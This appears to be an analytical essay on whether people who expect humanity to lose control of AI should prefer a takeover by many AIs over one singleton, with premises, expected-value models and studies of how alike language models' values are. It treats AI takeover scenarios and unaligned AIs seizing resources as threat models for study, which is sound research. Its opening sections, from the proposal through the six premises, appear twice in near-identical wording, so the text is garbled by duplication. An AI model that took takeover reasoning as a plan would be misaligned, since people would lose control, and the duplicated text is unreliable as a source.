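# Should people who expect to lose control of AI favor many AIs over one?

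## The proposal and the argument for it

If humans lost power to AI, a single dominant system might run the world, or several might share control, with none strong enough to overrule the rest. Philosophers and AI researchers have compared these two futures for more than a decade, mostly to work out which is more likely and which would be safer for people.

That comparison has led to a narrower proposal for pessimists, meaning people who think that humanity will probably lose control of advanced AI and that no international halt will come in time. Its proponents argue that if control is going to pass to AIs anyway, it would be better for it to pass to many than to one, and that people should act now to bring that about. People could do this by supporting more AI developers, spreading advanced capabilities to more countries and users (diffusion), or pressing companies to publish their models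 for anyone to run.

### What the terms mean

A singleton is a single decision-maker that holds lasting control over the world and can prevent rivals from arising. An AI that commanded the world's armies and data centers, and shut down every project that might produce a competitor, would be one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the word into this debate, uses it more broadly. According to *utopia in the fog*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he would also count a global governing body, or even a set of moral codes with the right properties. The pessimist worries about a singleton that is an AI.

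In a multipolar outcome, several agents hold decisive power and none can overrule all the others. An example would be three AIs from three rival companies, each running a third of the world's industry and none able to subdue the other two. An outcome with a single dominant agent is unipolar, and polarity is the number of independent centers of power. Some definitions of multipolarity are looser. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry covers any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which includes both the present, with people in charge, and a future in which people have no say. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how an AI takeoff might end, describes humanity's current situation as a potentially unstable multipolar arrangement. So a person can favor multipolarity and mean only that today's spread of power among human institutions should continue, whereas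 the pessimist means a spread of power among AIs after people have lost control.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. It could happen suddenly, or gradually, as governments and firms hand AIs one decision after another until nobody can take the decisions back. An AI takeover is a loss of control after which AIs decide how the world's resources are used. Pessimists worry about unaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their makers or humanity would endorse.

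A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder defeat all rivals and stay on top. In a draft on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein quote an example of Bostrom's in which one project is six months ahead of the next. Its AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its nearest rival reaches the self-improving stage. The lag is the time between the leading AI reaching a given capability and the next one reaching it, which is six months in this example. Much of the dispute over the proposal concerns how long the lag will be.

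Open weights are a model's trained parameters, which the developer releases so that anyone can run and modify the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek does this, so a university or a criminal can download one of its models, retrain it and use it without asking the company.

### A few AIs or millions of them

"Many AIs" could mean two very different situations. Suppose first that five AIs hold power, each with roughly a large country's resources. Each AI's best move depends on what the other four are likely to do. Alliances, threats, bargains and surprise attacks decide the outcome, so game theory is the natural tool for analyzing it.

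Suppose instead that the world holds millions of independent AIs, or the trillions that the AI researcher Beren Millidge pictures in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a transcript of a December 2025 talk. No single AI matters much to the others. The outcome depends on which kinds of AI copy themselves and gather resources fastest, so economics and evolutionary biology are useful for analyzing it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on such worlds. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom expects human wages to fall to about the price of the machines that could replace the workers, perhaps below what a person needs to live. If new AIs draw their resources from a common pool, their numbers will probably grow until resources run short, because selection favors whatever reproduces most.

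Ten million instances of one model count as a single center of power if they share a goal and act together.

Different policies would lead to different numbers of AIs. Funding a third or fourth leading laboratory, or agreeing to share the strongest systems among several governments, would tend to produce a contest among a few. Releasing open weights tends to produce a large population, though if its members descend from a handful of released models, they may be less varied than their number suggests. Arguments about one case do not carry over to the other, because a good reason to think that five AIs could hold each other in check is little evidence about what selection would do to a billion.

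### The six premises

Written out in full, the proposal depends on six premises:

1. Humanity is likely to lose control of advanced AI.
2. An international halt is unlikely to come in time.
3. A takeover by many AIs is better than a takeover by one.
4. Human choices can shift which of the two happens.
5. The shift would last.
6. Its side effects do not cancel the gain.

A pessimist here is someone who accepts premises 1 and 2, and the argument takes both as given. Some well-informed people hold views close to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI developments, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that he saw a roughly 25 to 30 percent chance of a future in which countries coordinate on AI and verify each other's hardware. The remaining 70 percent or so may include outcomes other than loss of control, so the figure supports premise 2 better than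 premise 1. Kokotajlo also thinks that in a world with a handful of superintelligent systems, those few minds would effectively control everything.

Premise 3 compares two outcomes that the pessimist already regards as bad. Anyone who thinks they are equally worthless can reject the argument here, because moving from one to the other would gain nothing.

Premise 4 could fail in two opposite ways. The first AI past some threshold might dominate whatever anyone does beforehand. Or several AIs might end up sharing power whatever anyone does, in which case the pessimist would be making sacrifices for something that was coming anyway. *Superintelligence 17* calls the economist Robin Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are likelier. That view does not support the proposal, because the more confident someone is in it, the less they should expect the proposal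 to achieve. The proposal is most useful to someone who thinks the odds are close and that policy could tip them.

Premise 5 is needed because a period with several AIs might end with only one. If a singleton emerges after ten years of rivalry, people have gained some years and perhaps a different singleton, which is much less than the proposal offers. Premise 6 concerns the proposal's downsides. More developers and freer access could speed up the race, give dangerous tools to people who would misuse them, and reduce any remaining chance of keeping control.

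Someone who grants the pessimist's outlook and is 80 percent sure of each of the other four premises should be only about 41 percent sure that all four hold, if the premises are independent. This figure is a rough guide, because the premises probably aren't quite independent and the later ones are matters of degree. Still, it shows why a good case for premise 3 alone, which gets the most attention, does little to establish the conclusion.

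### Three different aims

People who prefer many AIs to one may want any of three things, and they often argue as if these were the same.

Having many AIs instead of one could serve three aims. The first is human control. If several companies, governments and AI systems check each other, none can seize everything, and people stay in charge. The second is survival, where people lose control but go on living because the ruling AIs need their help, can't agree to get rid of them, or include a few that care about them. The third is value, meaning that an AI-run future contains more of what is worth having, whether or not humans survive.

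## The proposal and the argument for it

If humans no longer held power, a single dominant AI might run the world, or several AIs might share control, with none strong enough to overrule the rest. Philosophers and AI researchers have compared these two futures for more than a decade, mostly to work out which is more likely and which would be safer for people.

That comparison has led to a narrower proposal for pessimists, meaning people who think that humanity will probably lose control of advanced AI and that no international halt will come in time. The argument is that if control is going to pass to AIs anyway, it would be better for it to pass to many than to one, and that people should act now to bring that about. They could support more AI developers, spread advanced capabilities to more countries and users (diffusion), or press companies to publish their models for anyone to run.

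### What the terms mean

A singleton is a single decision-maker that holds lasting control over the world and can prevent rivals from arising. One example would be an AI that commanded the world's armies and data centers and shut down every project that might produce a competitor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the word into this debate, uses it more broadly. According to *utopia in the fog*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he would also count a global governing body, or even a set of moral codes with the right properties. The pessimist worries about a singleton that is an AI.

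In a multipolar outcome, several agents hold decisive power and none can overrule all the others. An example would be three AIs from rival companies, each running a third of the world's industry and none able to subdue the other two. Polarity is the number of independent centers of power, so an outcome with a single dominant agent is unipolar. Looser definitions cause some confusion. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry covers any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which includes both the present, with people in charge, and a future in which people have no say. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how an AI takeoff might end, describes humanity's current situation as a potentially unstable multipolar arrangement. So a person can favor multipolarity and mean only that power should stay spread among human institutions as it is today, while the pessimist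 means that several AIs should hold power if people lose control.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. It could happen suddenly, or gradually, as governments and firms hand AIs one decision after another until nobody can take the decisions back. An AI takeover is a loss of control after which AIs decide how the world's resources are used. Pessimists worry about unaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their makers or humanity would endorse.

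A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder defeat all rivals and stay on top. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in a draft on how many superintelligences to expect, quote an example of Bostrom's. The leading project's AI reaches each capability six months before the next project's AI, a gap called the lag. The leading AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. It therefore becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its nearest rival reaches the self-improving stage.

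Open weights are a model's trained parameters, which its developer releases so that anyone can run and modify the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek does this, so a university or a criminal can download one of its models, retrain it and use it without asking the company.

### A few AIs or millions of them

"Many AIs" can mean two very different situations. In one, five AIs might hold power, each with roughly a large country's resources. The best move for each depends on what the other four are likely to do. Alliances, threats, bargains and surprise attacks decide the result, and game theory is the natural tool for analyzing it.

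Suppose instead that the world holds millions of independent AIs, or the trillions that the AI researcher Beren Millidge pictures in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026, transcript of a December 2025 talk). No single AI matters much to the others. The outcome depends on which kinds of AI copy themselves and gather resources fastest, and economics and evolutionary biology are the useful tools for studying it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on such worlds. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom expects human wages to fall to about the price of the machines that could replace the workers, perhaps below what a person needs to live. If new AIs draw their resources from a common pool, their numbers will probably grow until resources run short, because selection favors whatever reproduces most.

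Copies of one model that share a goal and act together count as one center of power, even if there are ten million of them.

Different policies push toward different kinds of "many". Funding another leading laboratory, or sharing the strongest systems among several governments, would tend to produce a contest among a few AIs. Releasing open weights tends to produce a large population of AIs, though they may be less varied than their number suggests if they descend from a handful of released models. Arguments about one case do not carry over to the other. A good reason to think that five AIs could hold each other in check, for example, is hardly evidence of what selection would do to a billion.

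### The six premises

Written out in full, the proposal depends on six premises:

1. Humanity is likely to lose control of advanced AI.
2. An international halt is unlikely to come in time.
3. A takeover by many AIs is better than a takeover by one.
4. Human choices can shift which of the two happens.
5. The shift would last.
6. Its side effects do not cancel the gain.

The argument assumes premises 1 and 2, which are what make someone a pessimist. Some well-informed people hold similar views. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI developments, put the odds that countries will coordinate on AI and verify each other's hardware at roughly 25 to 30 percent. The remaining 70 percent or so may include futures without loss of control, so his estimate supports premise 2 better than premise 1.

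Premise 3 compares two outcomes that the pessimist already regards as bad. Anyone who thinks they are equally worthless has no reason to follow the argument further, since moving from one to the other would gain nothing.

Premise 4 could fail in two opposite ways. No matter what anyone does beforehand, the first AI past some threshold might dominate, or several AIs might end up sharing power. In the second case, the pessimist would be making sacrifices for an outcome that was coming anyway. *Superintelligence 17* names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are likelier. The more confident one is in Hanson's forecast, the less the proposal can achieve, so the forecast does not support it. The proposal has most to offer someone who thinks the two outcomes are about equally likely and that policy could change which one happens.

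Without premise 5, a period with several AIs might only delay the emergence of a single dominant one. If a singleton emerges after ten years of rivalry, people have gained some years and perhaps a different singleton, which is much less than the proposal is meant to achieve. Premise 6 concerns the proposal's possible harms. More developers and freer access could speed up the race, give dangerous tools to people who would misuse them, and reduce whatever chance remains of keeping control of AI.

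Doubts about these premises add up quickly. Someone who grants the pessimist's outlook and is 80 percent sure of each of the other four premises should be only about 41 percent sure that all four hold, if they are independent. They probably aren't quite independent, and some are matters of degree, so the figure is a rough guide. Still, a good case for premise 3 alone does little to establish the conclusion.

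### Three different aims

People who prefer many AIs to one may have any of three goals, and they often argue as if these were the same.

One aim of favoring many AIs is to keep humans in control. If companies, governments and AI systems check each other, none can seize everything, and people stay in charge. Another aim is human survival after people lose control. The ruling AIs might have some use for people, be unable to agree to get rid of them, or include a few that care about them. The last aim is a future run by AIs that contains more of what is worth having, whether or not any humans survive.

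Rival AIs could achieve human survival or a valuable future without achieving both. They might keep a small human population safe on Earth while turning the rest of the reachable universe into something pointless, which would leave very little value. They might also build a rich and varied civilization that has no place for humans.

The pessimist's proposal concerns survival and value, since the pessimist already considers human control unlikely. Most advocates of openness are concerned with human control instead. For example, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralized AI, recommends projects including personal AIs that negotiate deals for their owners, privacy tools, and encrypted models whose predictions only a human keyholder can unlock. All of these presuppose that AIs do what people want, or that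 people can still make them do so.

Her list of the dangers of a unipolar world has the same slant. It includes slow institutional decay, ruthless insiders who fight their way to the top of the one organization that matters, and the historical link between concentrated power and totalitarianism. These are failings of human organizations and would not apply to an unaligned singleton. Two of her other points do apply: one ruler could lock in its values permanently, and frightened rivals might launch a catastrophic first strike to prevent the takeover. Millidge's case for open models, in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023), fits the proposal even less well, because it depends on open models continuing to trail the leading laboratories by a significant margin, while the pessimist hopes that releases will close the gap.

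There are also weaker arguments about survival and value. On survival, a reader commenting on Duettmann's essay argues that two superintelligences might each be far beyond human power to control or defeat, yet human help could still decide a fight between them. On value, *The value of moral diversity*, from the research organization Forethought, estimates that a near-best future is most likely with somewhere between ten thousand and a million powerholders. The estimate assumes that powerholders differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen living people do. Unaligned AIs might differ from each other and from people far more than that, or far less if they came out of similar training, so the estimate gives the pessimist little more than an analogy.

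### Where the idea comes from

An early form of the proposal appears in Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 17* records the remark that a multipolar scenario might arise naturally, or that people might bring it about intentionally for safety. Bostrom was not recommending it. He worried that agents that spend everything on surviving and reproducing would outcompete agents that spend something on making the world better. His remedy, as *utopia in the fog* describes it, was a singleton that could keep this evolutionary process in check.

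Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closest to a systematic defense. In a draft, they tentatively judge that multipolar outcomes are safer for humanity in expectation, which supports premise 3. They argue for this partly with a thought experiment in which a tenth of all AIs turn out aligned. They also suggest that people might keep some influence inside coalitions, as small states do, even if most AIs are unaligned. For premise 4, they offer a model in which the outcome depends on the lag and on how long attacks and defenses take to prepare, and they list ways to influence the outcome.

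The draft gives much less support to the last two premises. In its basic model, a single encounter decides the outcome, and an AI that completes its defense in time is safe from then on, so the model assumes the lasting balance that premise 5 asserts. On premise 6, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that although more AI projects would shorten the lag, they would also make it harder for humanity to resolve never to build power-seeking AIs, and harder to detect and disable the ones that exist. They conclude that adding projects may not make people safer on balance. A pessimist can answer that humanity had little hope of doing these things anyway, which restates premises 1 and 2. This answer has some force, but giving up a slim hope is still a loss. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about other measures, such as making a failed attack worse for the attacker and leaving each AI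 unsure whether it is ahead. Their draft therefore supports multipolarity better than it supports the means that pessimists usually have in mind.

Duettmann makes a more modest claim, that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get. She says she is not trying to show that they are better or more likely.

Millidge defends a version of premise 3 for very large populations. In his 2026 transcript, he argues that competition produced human kindness and fairness, and might produce something recognizably similar among AIs if they have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated. His emphasis had changed markedly since *the singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023), where he called an aligned singleton the ideal scenario and warned that selection among AIs would wipe out every alignment technique. The two positions are compatible, since the pessimist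 does not expect an aligned singleton to be an option, but the earlier warning applies directly to the competing AIs the pessimist would get instead.

Nobody seems to have defended all six premises together. The closest may be a comment in the discussion under *Superintelligence 17*, whose writer suggested that a smart group could deliberately multiply near-finished superintelligences to create competition, and that a society of such minds might learn to tolerate people. The comment covers premises 3 and 4 in a few sentences. Writing on the risks of spreading the technology tends to count against the proposal. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even AIs that obey their owners may proliferate until there is a disaster, if they can improve themselves.

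Premise 5 has the weakest support. *Paths to singleton* allows that a multipolar world might persist or end in a singleton, but treats any singleton as overwhelmingly likely to be permanent. On that view, a balance among AIs has to hold for as long as the future lasts, because a would-be singleton needs to succeed only once.

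## Why several AIs with different goals might leave a better future than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two futures in which each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. In the first, one AI defeats all the others, so there is a 10 percent chance that the AI in power shares those values. In the second, many AIs share power, and about a tenth of them are aligned. They think people are more likely to survive in the second future, because some of the AIs in power would almost certainly advocate for them.

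That is plausible for survival, but much less so for the total amount of good in the future, because the expected share of resources under good values is the same either way. If N AIs hold equal shares, each controls 1/N of the resources and has a 0.1 chance of being aligned. The expected aligned share is N × 1/N × 0.1, or 10 percent, whatever N is. A larger N only makes the result more predictable. With one AI, the aligned share is either 0 or 100 percent, while with a hundred it will usually be between 4 and 16 percent.

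The advantage of having several AIs depends on how much good a small share of the universe's resources can do. Values are linear if twice the resources always produce twice the good. Someone who wants the universe to hold as many happy lives as possible has linear values. For that person, a guaranteed tenth of the universe is worth as much as a one-in-ten chance of all of it, so adding more AIs doesn't by itself make the future better.

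Human survival is a less demanding goal, since feeding and housing eight billion people would take a tiny fraction of the resources of a civilization spread across many galaxies. Suppose any aligned AI with a share of power would ensure it, and each of N AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is then 1 − 0.9^N, which is 10 percent with one AI, 41 percent with five, 65 percent with ten and 99.5 percent with fifty. Many values lie in between. If the good rises with the square root of the share of power held by aligned AIs, for example, a single AI is worth 0.10 in expectation on a scale from 0 to 1, and a very large population is worth about 0.32.

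Having more AIs can also lower the chance that humanity survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs are aligned, and their argument depends on how large that mass has to be. If aligned AIs must hold 30 percent of all power to protect people from the rest, a single AI still gives people a 10 percent chance. With ten AIs, the chance that three or more are aligned is 7 percent, and with a hundred AIs, the chance that thirty or more are aligned is below one in a million. A pessimist who thinks that a small aligned minority couldn't protect people should prefer one AI.

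### How trade could stretch a small share

Bargaining could make a small share of resources much more valuable, even to someone with linear values, who values each additional unit equally. A moral trade is a deal between agents with different values that leaves each better off by its own values.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. Suppose they instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, beginning with insects, and to keep some of every species. Each side might value that result at about 60, and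 would get it for certain. The deal works because the ecologists would much rather lose termites than large, majestic animals.

Tomasik expects each side's share of such a bargain to roughly match its chance of winning a fight, however good or bad its values are. An aligned AI with a fiftieth of the world's power would therefore start from a weak position. Tomasik also describes an agent that would rather fight than trade because it values a mind by the square of the matter in it. To this agent, a 50 percent chance of all the matter M is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

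In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill apply the idea to galaxies. Most people in their example hold common-sense views and would be content if the Milky Way became a pleasant place to live. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. In other cases, the same resources could serve two sets of values at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to build a society with plenty of both.

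Moorhouse and MacAskill think gains from trade are especially unlikely when both sides have linear values. They imagine Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters above all but worship different gods. Nothing Annie builds for her god is of any use to Bob, so each might as well keep their own resources. They also warn that threats could destroy more value than trade creates. Concentrated power makes trade less useful too, because when only a few agents hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values. The pessimist hopes that with many AIs, at least one of those holding power would have good values.

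### Rare good actors and their rivals

*The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, April 2026) gives a simple model of this hope and credits the model to MacAskill. The model has three types of powerholder. The good actors, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. Rivals also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for purposes that leave no room for the good actors' plans. Easygoers want a comfortable life in or near the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe.

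Forethought then imagines an auction of all the resources in space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby stars, leaving distant galaxies cheap for the good actors and rivals to divide. Almost all resources are far away, so the value of the future is roughly the good actors' share of the distant galaxies. With B good actors and R rivals, that share is B/(B + R).

The expected value follows from two steps. Let p be the rate of good actors among possible powerholders, q the rate of rivals and N the number of powerholders, each an independent draw. The chance that all N are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N, and in that case nobody develops the distant galaxies and the value is about zero. Otherwise at least one good actor or rival is present, and by symmetry the good actors hold an expected share of p/(p + q). The expected value is therefore:

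p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

Forethought's example sets the rates of good actors and rivals at 1 in 10,000 each. The expected value is then 0.0001 with one powerholder, 0.09 with a thousand and 0.43 with ten thousand. It levels off at 0.5, because good actors and rivals are equally common and end up with half the distant galaxies each. Below a few thousand powerholders, the value is close to the number of powerholders times the rate of good actors, so a contest among five would be worth about five times as much as a single ruler, but still only 0.0005.

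The same formula applies to the thought experiment with a 10 percent chance of alignment, once we assume what the unaligned AIs are like. The table shows expected value on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column uses Forethought's rates for people, and the others assume that 10 percent of AIs are good actors.

| Number of powerholders | People: 0.01% good, 0.01% rivals | AIs: 10% good, 90% rivals | AIs: 10% good, 10% rivals | AIs: 10% good, no rivals |
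|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Going from one AI to ten raises the expected value more than fourfold if most unaligned AIs are easygoers, but the number of AIs makes no difference if all of them are rivals. The benefit of having several AIs therefore depends heavily on whether unaligned AIs would want more without limit.

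Some plausible AI goals have a natural stopping point. An AI might want to finish its assigned tasks, protect its own memory or please a particular group of users, and it could do all of this with a tiny fraction of a galaxy. The unaligned AI of most takeover stories, which turns everything into one product, is a rival for resources. Even AIs with mostly modest goals might be rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very rich agents will spend most of their wealth on whichever of their preferences is slowest to reach its limit. They are writing about people, but the argument applies equally to an AI that wants ten things it can easily have and one thing without limit. Once it controlled a galaxy, it would devote nearly all its resources to the limitless goal.

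Forethought's rates are rough guesses. To qualify as a good actor, a person needs a strong commitment to doing good with most of their resources (0.1 to 50 percent of people), the right way of reflecting on values (10 to 50 percent of those) and the right starting intuitions (1 to 100 percent of those). Multiplying these ranges gives from 1 in a million people to 1 in 4. Forethought guesses that rivals are about as common as good actors, because both types have to care about distant galaxies.

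Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a less hopeful guess, that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. This implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind. If good actors are 1 in 10,000 people, they would then get about a thousandth of the distant galaxies instead of half. Trade would still multiply their share by ten, but others would control almost all of the future.

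### Goods that many agents want a little

A different kind of deal could help even if most powerholders are rivals. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, define a "moral public good" as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may care about it only slightly compared with private aims, so nobody pays for it alone, but everyone might gain if all of them paid.

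Forethought's essay on moral diversity gives a formula for when it is worthwhile for powerholders to contribute jointly to a shared good. Suppose each of N powerholders values its own projects at 1 per unit of resources and the shared good at m per unit, where m is less than 1. If only one powerholder contributes a unit, it gives up 1 and gains m, which is a loss. If all N contribute a unit, each gives up 1 and gains N × m, so the deal is worthwhile only if N is at least 1/m. For example, a good that everyone values at a hundredth of their own projects needs at least a hundred contributors.

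Forethought guesses that m is between one millionth and 1, with each power of ten equally likely. On that guess, the chance of having enough powerholders to fund a given shared good is about 12 percent with five powerholders, 50 percent with a thousand, and 100 percent with a million. As with good actors, a handful of AIs would get only a small part of the benefit. The powerholders also need a way to enforce the bargain, because each would do best by letting the others pay.

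Forethought adds a benefit that would mostly come earlier. A single ruler surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious argument against their values, while ten or a hundred powerful equals can challenge each other. This would matter for AIs whose values were still open to argument, but it seems less relevant to an AI that won't reconsider its goals.

### Destroyers

Having more powerholders also raises the chance that at least one is very bad. Forethought uses the term "destroyer" for an agent that would wipe out most of the value in the universe if it could. For example, a destroyer might burn up resources as it raced through space, or set off a physical catastrophe that spread from galaxy to galaxy.

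Let d be the rate of destroyers, and suppose that a single one reduces the value of the future to zero. The future is then worth something only if there are no destroyers and at least one good actor or rival, and the expected value becomes:

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

If good actors and rivals each occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and destroyers at 1 in a million, the value peaks at about 0.48 with some 27,000 powerholders. It falls to 0.18 with a million powerholders and is close to zero with ten million. Forethought is unsure of the destroyer rate, so it averages over rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, and finds that extra powerholders stop helping at around ten thousand.

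The rates for unaligned AIs could be much higher, which would make the best number of AIs far smaller. Suppose that 10 percent of AIs are good actors, 10 percent are rivals and 1 percent are destroyers. The best number is then 14, with an expected value of 0.42. By about 160 AIs, the expected value has fallen back to 0.10, the same as for a single AI. These rates are invented, but they show how a pessimist could favor a dozen AIs over one and still fear a world with thousands. Someone who holds this view should much prefer adding another leading laboratory to releasing weights to everyone.

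Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one agent could destroy so much on its own. The other powerholders would probably see the danger coming, and they could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. If they can police each other that well, the risk from a single destructive agent nearly disappears, and having more AIs becomes safer. AIs that had trouble keeping agreements would not have this protection.

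### Whether unaligned AIs would create value anyway

This arithmetic assumes that a future run by AIs can contain something worth having. For anyone who thinks it can't, p is zero for every AI that isn't working for people, and the only reason to value several AIs is that they might help humans survive. The rest of this section accepts the assumption and leaves aside the dispute over whether AIs could have experiences.

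A total utilitarian can go further and argue that unaligned AIs might create about as much value as humans would. Utilitarians don't favor human preferences over others, and unaligned AIs would have preferences of their own to satisfy. Humans also do poorly by utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians, and most favor leaving wild habitats alone however much the animals in them suffer. When people breed animals in large numbers, they usually do it to eat them. Richer humans would probably spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The AIs will have absorbed human ideas about what is valuable from human writing, so their goals are unlikely to be as arbitrary as making paperclips.

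The best reply is that most of the value in a large future will come from agents deliberately trying to create it. A unit of computing devoted to making good lives could produce far more value than one used for ordinary economic activity, where good lives are at most a by-product. Suppose that 10 percent of people want to create as much value as possible while 90 percent compete for status. The status-seekers will compete for fine views on Earth and famous stars, and the 10 percent can buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. The habits of the average human then matter much less than whether a committed minority exists. Some humans hold such values, but nobody knows whether any unaligned AI would. Aiming at good experiences may not be enough either, because two agents could disagree so much about which experiences are best that each regards the other's work as a hundred times less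 valuable than its own.

Selfish happiness counts too, as a defender of unaligned AIs could point out. An AI that gives itself an intense pleasure adds as much to total happiness as one that gives the same pleasure to somebody else. But selfish agents have little reason to create billions of new beings, so a universe they controlled would probably be thinly populated. A deliberate effort to fill the universe with good lives would produce far more happiness.

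This dispute affects the case for many AIs. If unaligned AIs create plenty of value as a by-product of pursuing their own ends, a single unaligned AI would do so too, and the pessimist has little reason to give anything up for more AIs. If value depends on rare agents who aim at it, a future with one AI is very likely to miss out on it, and extra AIs can be worth a lot. The reply therefore makes AI-run futures look worse in general, but it supports premise 3.

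### How many independent draws there would be

The formulas treat each powerholder as an independent random draw. Forethought assumes that powerholders vary as much as people ordinarily do, and calls this a major limitation because a small group of people who seize power together will tend to share a background. AIs trained in similar ways could be even more alike.

The earlier figures hold if the 10 percent chance of alignment describes luck in individual training runs, with each run's outcome independent of the others. But it might instead describe uncertainty about the training methods. If the leading developers all train on similar data in similar ways, there may be a 10 percent chance that these methods work. Nearly all the AIs would then be aligned, or nearly none would.

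The benefit of having many AIs shrinks quickly if they might all be aligned or misaligned together. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance that either all of them are aligned or none are, and a 10 percent chance that they are independent. Fifty AIs then have only a 19 percent chance of including an aligned one, compared with 99.5 percent if they are fully independent. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the chance is 55 percent. In the extreme case of copies of one open model, even a million would add almost nothing to the chance.

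*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of ten AI models, five American and five Chinese. It used 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each question offered four actions, and each action reflected a different one of ten basic human values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. For every pair of models, the correlation between how often they favored each value was at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 47 human participants, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

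These figures probably overstate the contrast. Each participant answered only about 110 of the questions, so chance affected the human scores much more than the models'. Huang and colleagues also found that a model's answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with the actions it chose. Even so, the close agreement between American and Chinese models counts against the idea that a race between countries would by itself produce AIs with different values.

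In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and placed the results on the same map of ten values as 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The models fell in a small region at the edge of the human range or just beyond it. Most models were further from the nearest country's population than any two countries were from each other.

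Zhang and colleagues found more variety within that region than Huang and colleagues did. Universalism came first for Gemini 2.5 Pro, achievement for Claude Opus 4.6 and stimulation for GPT-4.1. Smaller open models varied more than the large closed ones. The two studies also disagree about how much models resemble people, so the answer seems to depend on the test. Huang and colleagues found that the models' average choices matched the average human's almost perfectly. Both studies found that models resemble each other more than people resemble each other.

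*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) found less agreement in a test where models had to act on their choices. Twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks and then started on the ones they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, the models ranked the types of question in a similar order, with a median correlation of 0.79. When the tasks were longer pieces of professional work, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6. Several pairs of models showed no agreement or slightly opposite preferences. This is probably the most relevant of the three studies for the pessimist, because an AI that holds power will be acting, not answering a questionnaire. But a preference for technical work over real estate work is very different from a goal for the universe.

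Models seem to become more alike as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues inferred how strongly models preferred various outcomes and found that larger models had more similar preferences. They suspect this is because developers first train their models on heavily overlapping data. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, even when different companies built them on different designs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These shared errors suggest that a training method that goes wrong at one company may go wrong in the same way at others, though they don't show that the models share values.

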